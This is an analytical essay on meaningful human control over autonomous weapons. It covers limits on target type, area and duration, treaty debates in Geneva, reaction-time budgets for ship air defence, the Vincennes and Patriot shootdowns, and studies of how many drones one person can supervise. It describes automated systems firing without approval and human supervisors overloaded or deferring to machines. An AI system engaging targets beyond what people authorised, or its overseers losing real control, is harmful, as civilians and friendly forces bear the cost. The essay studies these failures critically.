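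A commander in the field then authorises the operation. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO does this for planned attacks. Staff compile a file on each target and check how reliable the intelligence is, legal advisers help to decide whether the target is lawful, and the commander approves a list. Staff cannot compile such a file on the launchers in the valley, because nobody has found them. The commander has to approve a class of targets in an area instead, and so needs to know what else is there, how often people pass through, and how the weapon behaves in such terrain. Outdated intelligence is a danger even with individually approved targets. Sari notes that the Danish and Norwegian military manuals require forces to keep reassessing a target between its approval and the attack.

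Planners and operators turn the commander's authorisation into settings. They enter the search boundaries, the start and end times, the target profiles and the order of strikes if the weapon finds several launchers. They also set, or accept from the designers, how close a match must be before the weapon strikes. A looser setting means the weapon will miss fewer launchers but hit more lorries by mistake, so they need the error rates from testing to choose sensibly. They must also enter the settings correctly, since one wrong digit in a coordinate could move the search to the next valley.

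The operator who activates the weapon has the last chance to notice that something has changed, such as refugees on the valley road. The operator needs recent information to notice the change and the authority to refuse the launch. An operator with neither information nor discretion adds no real control. The British military manual, which Sari quotes, makes everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers responsible for precautions if they have any discretion in how the attack is carried out. An operator who may delay the launch therefore shares this responsibility.

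### Limits on targets, area, time and number

Commanders and planners can set four main kinds of limit before launch, one of which is the type of target. According to the United Nations transcript of the September session, the ICRC asked governments to restore wording that would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank is such an object wherever it stands, whereas a farmhouse is a military objective only while soldiers use it, and they may leave after the weapon is launched. The restriction therefore lowers the risk that the object is civilian by the time the weapon hits it, but it does not prevent the weapon from mistaking a tractor for a tank.

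A limit on the number of engagements does help with that problem. A weapon that mistakes one lorry for a launcher will probably mistake similar lorries too. If it needs fresh authorisation after two strikes, it can destroy at most two lorries before it has to stop. Denmark nevertheless welcomed the removal of this limit from the draft text.

Limits on area and duration reduce the chance that conditions will change after people have made their decision. China wanted the text to keep only target types. It thought that also naming scale, duration and area was too restrictive, because different battles call for different measures. The United States observed that changing the time or place of an attack is sometimes better than narrowing it. For example, searching the valley at three in the morning may endanger fewer people than a shorter search at noon.

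A simple calculation shows how much these limits can achieve. Suppose the valley has no civilians in it when the mission begins, and civilians then enter at random at an average rate of *r* an hour. Divide a mission of *t* hours into *n* short intervals. The chance that somebody enters during any one interval is about *rt/n*, so the chance that nobody enters during the mission is about (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rt*), so the chance that at least one civilian enters is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

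If arrivals average one every two hours (*r* = 0.5), the chance of at least one arrival is 8% in ten minutes and 86% in four hours. The table also shows the chances if the army searches only part of the valley and the arrival rate falls in proportion to the area.

| Area searched | Arrivals per hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole valley | 0.5 | 8% | 39% | 86% |
| Half | 0.25 | 4% | 22% | 63% |
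| A quarter | 0.125 | 2% | 12% | 39% |

The chance of an arrival depends only on the arrival rate multiplied by the search time, so searching a quarter of the valley for four hours carries the same chance as searching all of it for one hour. A commander who would accept at most a 5% chance could search the whole valley for about six minutes.

These are the chances that the valley stops being empty, not the chances that somebody dies. A civilian who arrives may leave again, or may never go near a launcher or anything the weapon mistakes for one. The calculation also depends on several assumptions that may fail:

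- **The area is empty at the start.** The clock really starts when somebody last checked. If the latest drone pictures are an hour old at launch, a ten-minute mission has a 44% chance of an arrival, rather than 8%.
- **The rate stays constant.** A market day, a reopened road or the attack itself could change it, for instance by drawing rescuers to the first explosion.
- **People arrive independently.** If the same number of people come in families of five, there are fewer arrivals, and the four-hour figure falls from 86% to 33%. But each arrival then puts five people at risk.
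- **The rate falls in proportion to the area.** If people mainly enter by crossing the boundary, the rate may depend on its length instead. Cutting a square to a quarter of its area only halves its perimeter, so the four-hour figure would be 63% rather than 39%.

The calculation also shows why no single time limit could suit every place. The newer version of the Israeli Harpy can search for up to nine hours, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini. Over this valley, a search that long would have a 99% chance of a civilian arriving. In a desert where one civilian passes every hundred hours on average, the chance would be 9%, about the same as for ten minutes over the valley. Governments that object to fixed numbers in a treaty therefore have a valid concern, but a commander still has to choose a time limit for each mission, and choosing it well requires some estimate of who is likely to arrive.

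### What should these decisions achieve?

A commander could fill in every setting and still have little idea what the weapon will do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes that having a human supervisor does not guarantee effective supervision, particularly when a system's pace and scale far exceed human abilities. Scholars have therefore proposed more demanding tests of control.

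Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to people who act through machines, and derive two necessary conditions for such control.

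Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Even if there are no children at the target, the system meets this condition only if it would have registered them and behaved as the responsible people would want had they been there. The "tracing" condition requires that people can trace the outcome back to at least one human being in the chain of design and operation. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. If a pilot could not have known that a system would prevent a safe manoeuvre, responsibility may instead lie with the system's designers or inspectors.

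Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of the strike, and the reasons the system tracks can be those of designers or legislators instead of the operator. Decisions made before launch could therefore satisfy both conditions in principle. In practice, the weapon in the valley would struggle to meet the tracking condition. If its sensors cannot detect children, it would strike whether or not they were there, so on a strict reading it fails even when the valley is empty. Prior limits can partly compensate by keeping the weapon away from places where this defect would matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability, which might permit tightly limited missions, but they do not set one. They also accept that a system under meaningful control can serve bad ends, so passing their test would not make an attack lawful.

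Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, argue that human control has to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, ensure that courts can hold someone criminally responsible, and keep decisions about life and death with moral agents. They distinguish five levels of control, and the level required depends on the use. At the highest level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a person chooses among targets suggested by a program. The third level is human approval, and the fourth is human supervision. At the lowest, the weapon pursues goals set beforehand with no further human involvement.

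They would require one of the top two levels by default. Governments could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. For instance, if a weapon only defends against incoming missiles and shells in orderly surroundings, supervision could be enough. Human approval could be enough when planners have already chosen a target and the operator needs only to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as long searches, machine learning and swarming, would generally call for the stricter levels.

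Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the lowest level, and with it what they describe as the Dutch government's approach, which places meaningful control in the planning of the attack. They argue that this may work for targets whose existence and location planners already know, but not for targets that turn up during a mission. They call reliance on prior limits alone "boxed autonomy" and accept it only if the limits on space and time are so tight that a targeting decision reliably traces back to a person. A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of enemy tanks meets this condition, even if each missile picks its own tank. They admit that a Brimstone missile searching for targets inside a "kill box" is a borderline case, but conclude that it fails because the operator believes there are valid targets in the box while the missile determines which objects to hit.

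This model accounts for differences between weapons that a single standard would miss, but its exceptions need international agreement. Until governments agreed on them, the default would forbid even a ship's automatic guns, which Amoroso and Tamburrini find largely unobjectionable. A treaty based on this model would therefore need to contain its main exceptions from the start. Governments would probably take a long time to write them, since they cannot agree on the order of three words.

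Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders prepare such decisions through an "advance control directive", in which they would authorise beforehand what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for people to follow. She bases the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones so that people could think about each choice at a human pace.

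The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can operate in, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised, and specify what the weapon must record. The commander who signs it would need detailed knowledge of the weapon, including when it halts, and some skill in reasoning about probabilities. More senior officers would need a summary of the main decision points. Devitt argues, by analogy with medical consent, that a commander given misleading or partial information has not decided freely and cannot bear full moral responsibility for the decision.

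Devitt acknowledges a "wealth of evidence" that advance care directives in medicine fail to produce the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that patients and doctors discussed. She replies that armies can restrict machines to functions they can plan for, and that a machine will stick to the agreement. The first point is sound, but the second seems to weaken her case. A doctor who sees that a directive does not fit the situation can at least hesitate, whereas a machine that cannot depart from its orders will carry them out. The analogy is also flawed because a patient's directive covers the patient's own body, while a commander's mostly puts other people at risk. An advance control directive would still record what a commander knew and intended better than a set of coordinates and a launch time would.

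The three proposals would treat a one-hour search of the valley differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the weapon would hold off if children appeared. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably not allow the search unless a person chose or approved each target. Devitt does not say whether any particular mission is justified, but would require anyone who believes one is to set out the reasons beforehand and sign them.

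### Is a decision before activation enough?

Delegates in Geneva argued over control before launch on 1 September 2026. The chair had proposed a sentence under which human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway read this to mean that a determination before activation is enough. Its delegate said that it can be enough, but not always, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, which may require reassessing an attack as circumstances change. Norway wanted people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgements, but said this did not mean constant direct control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point.

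Pakistan objected to the word "provided" because it thought the word could turn the determination into a substitute for control. A government could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could do little or nothing to constrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A diligent commander may take great care and still have no capacity to constrain the weapon.

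Israel had already objected to the same words for the opposite reason, fearing that they might require a human determination for each specific use of a weapon and leave too little room for measures people take beforehand. It said that the law does not require a human determination at all, and wanted the text to focus on whether the use complies with the law rather than on how people reach decisions.

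Israel's answer is difficult to sustain because the rules on precautions do regulate how people prepare an attack. They require people to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, which Sari explains is a duty of conduct rather than a guarantee of the result. A commander can therefore check a target carefully and still be wrong without breaking the rule, but a lucky outcome does not excuse a failure to check. The word "feasible" does give Israel some support, because the law does not require a second check that nobody could carry out. Finland similarly noted that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people can no longer abort the attack. The United States took a middle position and proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement to the extent feasible.

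Sari objects more fundamentally to treating activation as the moment of decision, because the duty to verify concerns the particular object that the weapon will strike. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a particular object is a launcher or a lorry. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that this object is the one to attack. When a weapon finds its own targets, nobody can complete the last task at activation, because no particular object has been identified yet.

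Sari compares two configurations to show how much this leaves to the machine. In the first, modelled on the Harpy, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set the required level of certainty. The weapon flies to its area and circles, listening for radar emissions. It dives on the transmitter when it detects a matching signal, and aborts if the radar stops emitting. The machine does only a modest part of the verification, because it recognises the target by the feature that defines the target class and strikes at once, so it does not have to track the target for long.

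The other configuration is a hypothetical one that Sari bases on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets from images. In the bomb's standard use, a person assigns a target to each weapon before release. Sari's version instead searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. It classifies each object it detects, ranks those that qualify, divides its attack among them and follows each chosen object until impact. It also relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, as when a classifier used snow to identify wolves. If it could adjust its own target profiles or thresholds, it would begin to change the decision that people made before launch.

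Sari argues that the ICRC's view that people must make all the legal judgements in advance would make every autonomous weapon unlawful if applied consistently. The ICRC does not believe that all such weapons are unlawful. Sari would rather let machines carry out parts of the verification if they can do so well enough. But where people could feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, he thinks the law requires their involvement, other things being equal.

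The ICRC's position seems less self-defeating than Sari suggests, although he is right that some of the checking happens after launch. Suppose a commander has good grounds to believe that, for the next ten minutes, nothing in a small area except rocket launchers could match the weapon's profile. The commander has then arguably done everything feasible to verify the target, even though the weapon will determine which launcher to hit. This reasoning works only for short missions in small, well-observed areas, against targets with features that civilian objects do not share. These limits, which are close to what the ICRC wants, would rule out a four-hour search of the valley with a camera and a learned profile.

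Norway's qualified answer therefore seems the best of those offered in Geneva. A decision before activation can be enough if the facts behind it are likely to hold throughout the mission. Otherwise, a person or a machine has to check them again.

Even if the Harpy identifies radars very reliably, Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that an enemy can quickly move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital. Sari accepts that nobody can fully assess the expected civilian harm until the weapon has selected a target. One of his solutions is to program weapons before launch to break off an attack whenever they detect a risk to civilians, though he concedes that this would severely limit their usefulness. A weapon that senses only radar signals could not break off in this way, because it cannot detect the school or hospital.

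## Is there enough time for a human to intervene?

A person watching an autonomous weapon might notice a school that its sensors cannot detect, and stop the attack. This takes time even if the radio link works, and some weapons leave very little.

The available time has to cover six steps. A sensor must detect an object, and a computer must track it long enough to establish its course and speed. Somebody must then understand what the object is, decide what to do and give an order. Finally, the order must take effect, which may mean waiting for an interceptor to fly out or for a drone to turn away. Machines have made detection and tracking very fast, and the last step depends mostly on physics, so people have whatever time remains for the three steps in between.

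### A missile approaching a ship

The curve of the Earth hides a missile that flies just above the sea until it is quite close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see it is roughly

distance in km ≈ 4.12 (√radar height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. The 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, which engineers increase by a third because the atmosphere normally bends radar waves slightly downwards.

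If a ship's radar is 25 metres above the water and a missile flies at 4 metres, the missile comes into view about 29 km away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in 96 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes 32 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. Suppose their interceptor also averages 900 metres a second and they want it to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to fly that far, during which the faster missile covers another 5 km. They must therefore launch while the faster missile is still 10 km away, or the slower one 6.7 km away. If the radar and computers need ten seconds to confirm the track and prepare the launch, the budget looks like this:

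| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 96 seconds | 32 seconds |
| From first sight to latest launch | 74 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Left for people | 64 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Left for people if the crew want time for a second shot | 50 seconds | None |

The last row assumes that the crew need five seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed. To have time for a second shot at the faster missile, they would have had to launch the first interceptor just before the missile came into view. Removing human approval wouldn't give them enough time, because the radar and computers need ten seconds, so the crew would still have to see the missile when it was about 38 km away. That would take a radar about 52 metres above the water, roughly twice as high as theirs.

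Eleven seconds may be enough to approve one shot if the crew already expect an attack, since very few civilian objects fly just above the sea at 900 metres a second. But if eight missiles arrive together, the crew have eight seconds for each of the slower type and less than a second and a half for each of the faster type.

Governments can also give crews more time for judgement by buying radar aircraft. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle see the same missile 234 km away, giving the crew 13 minutes' warning if it is the slower type and more than four minutes if it is the faster one. The ship's interceptors may not reach that far, but the crew could use those minutes to work out what is coming.

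### How Phalanx and Aegis divide the work

The United States began to automate air defence after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and the threat of atomic bombers hastened the change, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). SAGE, the system that directed American continental air defence from the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars to track aircraft and showed its operators which defences could reach each one. The operators then ordered the interception. Ships faced a harder problem. The navy developed the Aegis air-defence system because it realised that its older weapons could not cope with many anti-ship missiles arriving almost at once, according to CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a conversation with Rear Admiral Tom Druggan.

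Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a ship's last defence. Sari notes that in automatic mode it needs no operator input, even to assess whether it has destroyed the threat. In manual mode it does everything up to a "recommend fire" alert, and then an operator has to fire. The gun has a range of only a kilometre or two. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses the last 2 km in under seven seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres a second does so in just over two seconds, so an operator who waits for the alert has almost no time to question it. The more useful decision is the crew's earlier choice of whether to put the gun in automatic mode.

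Aegis controls longer-range missiles and gives the crew more choices. Operators enter "doctrine statements", which set the conditions under which the computer acts. A statement might cover anything that approaches from one direction above a certain speed, below a certain height and without a friendly identification code. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes four modes, called Manual, Semi-Auto, Auto SM and Auto-Special. The computer does progressively more of the work in the first three, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at whatever meets the doctrine unless the crew stop it. The first three modes are forms of human approval, and the fourth is human supervision. A crew that switches to Auto-Special relies heavily on prior limits, because the doctrine statements already determine what Aegis will attack.

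Air defence was also Singapore's reason for objecting to Ireland's proposal in Geneva. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore said that the words "throughout the operation of the system" implied constant human control, and that this contradicts the idea of autonomy. It added that when threats arrive within seconds, a person would probably lack "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully".

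Norway replied that people need only be able to apply judgement when the law requires it. The crew of an Aegis ship could meet this requirement by choosing the doctrine carefully and switching out of Auto-Special when an airliner approaches.

This answers Singapore's objection in most cases. But if an airliner crosses the line of fire during those eleven seconds, the law requires a new judgement and nobody can make one. The crew can reduce that risk only beforehand, for example by writing a doctrine statement that excludes anything flying as high as an airliner, or by staying out of automatic mode near civilian air routes.

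### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis did not decide to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, made that decision, and he had several times as long as the crew in the ship-defence example. The main events, in Iranian time, were these:

- **10:17:** The airliner takes off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes, already fighting Iranian gunboats, detects it almost at once.
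- **About 10:18:** An operator picks up an identification code that the crew associate with Iranian F-14 fighters, and they label the aircraft an F-14.
- **From 10:19:** The crew broadcast warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. The aircraft does not respond.
- **About 10:21:** Rogers tells his superiors that he intends to fire if the aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles (37 km).
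- **10:24:** Rogers authorises the attack. Two missiles leave the ship and hit the airliner about twenty seconds later.

Captain Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The investigation found that Aegis had worked properly. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily, but men in the control room told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship. The operator had left his identification equipment pointed at the airport at Bandar Abbas, so the military code he picked up probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. One officer warned that the approaching aircraft might be commercial. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data.

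artificial-weapons.pages.dev's *AEGIS Combat System (AI)* calls the shootdown a case of "autonomous weapon misidentification", which is wrong. The crew misidentified the aircraft, and a person in the chain of command approved the attack. In terms of the time budget, detection and tracking went well, and the failure came in understanding. (Patriot missile crews later made something like the opposite error, by trusting wrong classifications from their system.)

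It is hard to know whether more time would have saved the airliner. Another minute might have let someone check the reported descent against the height on the display, but it might also have given the crew longer to reinforce one another's mistake. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, watched the same aircraft over the same minutes and judged it not to be a threat, which suggests that time pressure alone does not explain the error. Automatic mode would have been safer only if the doctrine statements excluded a climbing airliner that did not answer warnings.

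### How many machines can one person supervise?

A supervisor with plenty of time for one weapon may have too little for twenty. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple way to estimate the limit, which they call fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then spends helping it. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort" for the second, because much of it is thinking that nobody can easily time.) One robot takes up a fraction of the person's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

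fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

For example, suppose a drone can search for 270 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of help. Each drone then takes up 30 seconds in every 300, or a tenth of the supervisor's time. The formula gives 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10 drones per supervisor.

This estimate can easily be too high, because interaction time grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide each interaction into choosing which robot to help, grasping its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. The first two steps get harder as the group grows, and they suspect that grasping the situation limits fan-out most. Suppose each interaction takes 20 seconds plus one second for every drone in the group. In a test with a single drone, an interaction would take 21 seconds, which gives a predicted fan-out of almost 14. But with 14 drones each interaction would take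 34 seconds, and the supervisor would fall steadily behind with any more than ten.

People also misjudge how long they can leave a machine alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can actually manage by itself from the time its supervisor thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots the supervisor manages in practice. In the paper's experiment, the two most common formulas for fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, both overestimated that number.

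Another problem is that the formula uses averages, while requests for help tend to bunch together. If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly 30 seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of 30*b* ÷ 2(1 − *b*) seconds, where *b* is the fraction of time the supervisor is busy. The average wait is 15 seconds if the supervisor is busy half the time, and two and a quarter minutes if the supervisor is busy nine-tenths of the time. Unlike a drone inspecting a roof, which can hover until somebody is free, a drone diving at the wrong lorry will keep diving during the wait.

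Decisions bunch together much more during an attack, because weapons that reach an area together tend to find targets together. If twenty drones each find a target within the same minute, their supervisor has three seconds for each. A proper check takes 30 seconds, so checking all twenty would take ten minutes. By the end of the first minute, the supervisor has dealt with only two. Under human approval, the other eighteen drones hold their fire and may lose their targets, while under human supervision they attack without a check. A rule that allows supervision therefore needs to limit how many attacks can begin at once, whatever the average workload.

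### What experiments with drones and swarms have found

Even one machine can be demanding to watch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored either a simulated car or a simulated drone while up to three others converged on it from about 50 metres away, fast enough to reach it in just over three seconds. Participants reported less awareness and a higher workload with the drone, around which hazards could appear at three heights. A vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were improved their awareness without adding to their workload, so better equipment can restore some of a supervisor's lost awareness. However, participants rated their own awareness, and they only had to report the hazards, not intervene.

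*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested awareness more directly. Six experienced drone pilots used a miniature 3D model of the city, shown in a headset, to supervise simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what the drones were doing and what would happen next.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
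|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status and safety (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, as rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

With ten drones, the pilots still knew roughly how the mission was going, and each drone was almost as productive as before. But their awareness of the drones' safety had fallen by about a quarter, a decline that an army could miss if it judged its supervisors only by results. With fifteen drones, pilots largely stopped planning and waited for alerts. One said that five would be comfortable, ten would be "pushing it", and fifteen was something to do only in a simulator. Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) of 10.6, but they treat it as an upper bound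 and consider five to ten more realistic. The study had only six pilots, too few to establish a limit, and they were inspecting buildings, which is easier than finding an enemy who hides.

People can direct more machines if they don't control each one individually. *To Swarm or Not to Swarm* (Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of controlling 20 simulated drones in a search and rescue at sea. Participants found more objects, with a lower workload and better awareness, when they assigned areas to the whole swarm than when they set a route for each drone. Offering both methods worked less well than swarm control alone, partly because participants then had to choose between them.

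Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that operators must control robots in groups to manage large numbers of them, but that this reduces their ability to observe and direct individual robots. This matters little in a search for survivors, because somebody can check each discovery afterwards. But a person who assigns an area to a swarm of armed drones is mostly setting limits in advance, even if a screen shows every drone.

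Sudden changes in the number of drones also make them harder to monitor. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. They were less accurate when the number of drones had jumped by eight or more since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same, but small changes made little difference. The task is artificial, since software could easily report a missing drone, but a raid often begins with a jump of this kind.

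The most optimistic result comes from a military exercise in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Two commanders took turns directing swarms of around 100 real and virtual robots at an American army training site. They assigned tasks such as surveying a building to groups of robots, which planned their own routes. The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, mainly from signals such as heart rate, breathing and speech, and only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates indicated overload.

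Some periods were harder than the average. On the day important visitors came to watch, the team launched as many robots as possible at the start, and overload rose to 16.2% of estimates in the first 35 minutes. The longest continuous overload that day lasted more than three and a half minutes, while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active. A supervisor overloaded for that long could miss a great deal. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017, and colleagues watched for safety problems and changed batteries.

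The robots identified enemies and civilians by reading printed tags, and their responses were largely automatic. The exercise therefore supports the claim that one trained person can direct 100 robots, but it provides little evidence about whether that person could judge 100 attacks. The other experiments did not test this either.

### Who sets the deadline?

The captain of a ship under missile attack has to decide quickly because the enemy sets the pace. An air force working through a list of buildings mostly sets its own pace and can nearly always take longer over each one, even though it too may describe its decisions as urgent.

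The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about the war in Ukraine, describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than it prevents. The article also describes Avengers, a Ukrainian program that can find up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in images from drones and cameras. People check its findings and decide what to attack.

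Twelve thousand objects a week is about one every 50 seconds, day and night, which is too many for one person to check properly. If each check takes five minutes, the total is 1,000 hours, or the working week of 25 analysts. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so those analysts would be needed elsewhere. But Ukraine could also check only the objects it has the ammunition to attack, which are probably far fewer. The shortage of time therefore comes from decisions about staff and the number of strikes, which commanders can change.

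The Cipher Brief recommends keeping human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions and using supervised autonomy for rapid defence against large numbers of threats. It also suggests capping how many priority alerts one person receives. This is sensible, but a rule based on speed alone would give an army a reason to speed up its own attacks until approval looked impractical. It would be better to ask what would happen if the person took another minute. A missile might hit the ship, but for most buildings on a target list, the strike would happen a minute later.

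A force attacking a rocket launcher that is preparing to fire on a town faces a real deadline, although it may have minutes rather than seconds to act. A defender's own choices can also create a deadline. The USS Vincennes had pursued gunboats into Iranian waters, beneath a civilian air route, before its captain had to decide within minutes what was flying towards him.

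## Do people who approve targets really judge them?

An officer who has ten minutes to consider a target can still approve it without thinking. The records would then show that a named person authorised the strike, even though the machine had in effect chosen the target. Armies rely on human approval for both weapons and decision-support systems. The protection this gives depends on whether the approver would notice a bad target.

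### When is trusting a machine a mistake?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or their own judgement should lead them to reject it. It can cause what psychologists call errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. For example, they might strike a lorry that software has mislabelled as a rocket launcher. It can also cause errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

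Relying on a machine is often reasonable. Suppose software decides correctly whether a vehicle is a launcher 95% of the time, an officer working alone does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The software is right and the officer wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and the officer is right and the software wrong in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. The software is therefore right in 83% of their disagreements, and an officer who always overruled it would make the results worse. But an officer with a clear, recent photograph might be right 99% of the time, and would then be right in 84% of disagreements.

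Both results depend on the officer's errors being independent of the software's. If the officer checks a suggestion against the same old file that the software used, they will make the same errors and the check will add nothing.

A high approval rate does not prove automation bias. If 90 of every 100 suggested targets are lawful, a perfect reviewer approves those 90. A reviewer who approves 97 has caught at most three of the ten unlawful ones, yet the two approval rates look similar. The share of unlawful targets that reviewers reject would be much more informative, but an army can calculate it only if it finds out which targets were unlawful.

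### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery tracked a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the Patriot's. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, and its crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded in 2004 that the criteria for this classification were too broad, and that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms.

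On 2 April another Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the officer in charge ordered the launchers readied but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, killing the pilot. Unlike the first crew, which had approved a false classification, this crew had not realised that readying the launchers amounted to approval.

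The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Such trust was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

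John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews' performance after the shootdowns. He criticised training that consisted largely of routine drills because it taught crews how to operate the system but not when to doubt it. In *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report for CNAS, he concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also warned that people are bad at watching a machine for rare failures, which suggests better training can solve only part of the problem.

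### What experiments have found

Two studies published in 2024 strengthened fears of automation bias. The first, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study reveals little about experts.

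The other study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), produced a more alarming result. More than 500 students and online volunteers tried to tell enemies from civilians in images they saw only briefly. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identifications about three-fifths of the time in one experiment and two-thirds in the other. Making the robot more humanlike increased their trust only modestly. The participants were not soldiers, and they could not look at the image again after the robot disagreed.

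Newer experiments with military participants have mostly found less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
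| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
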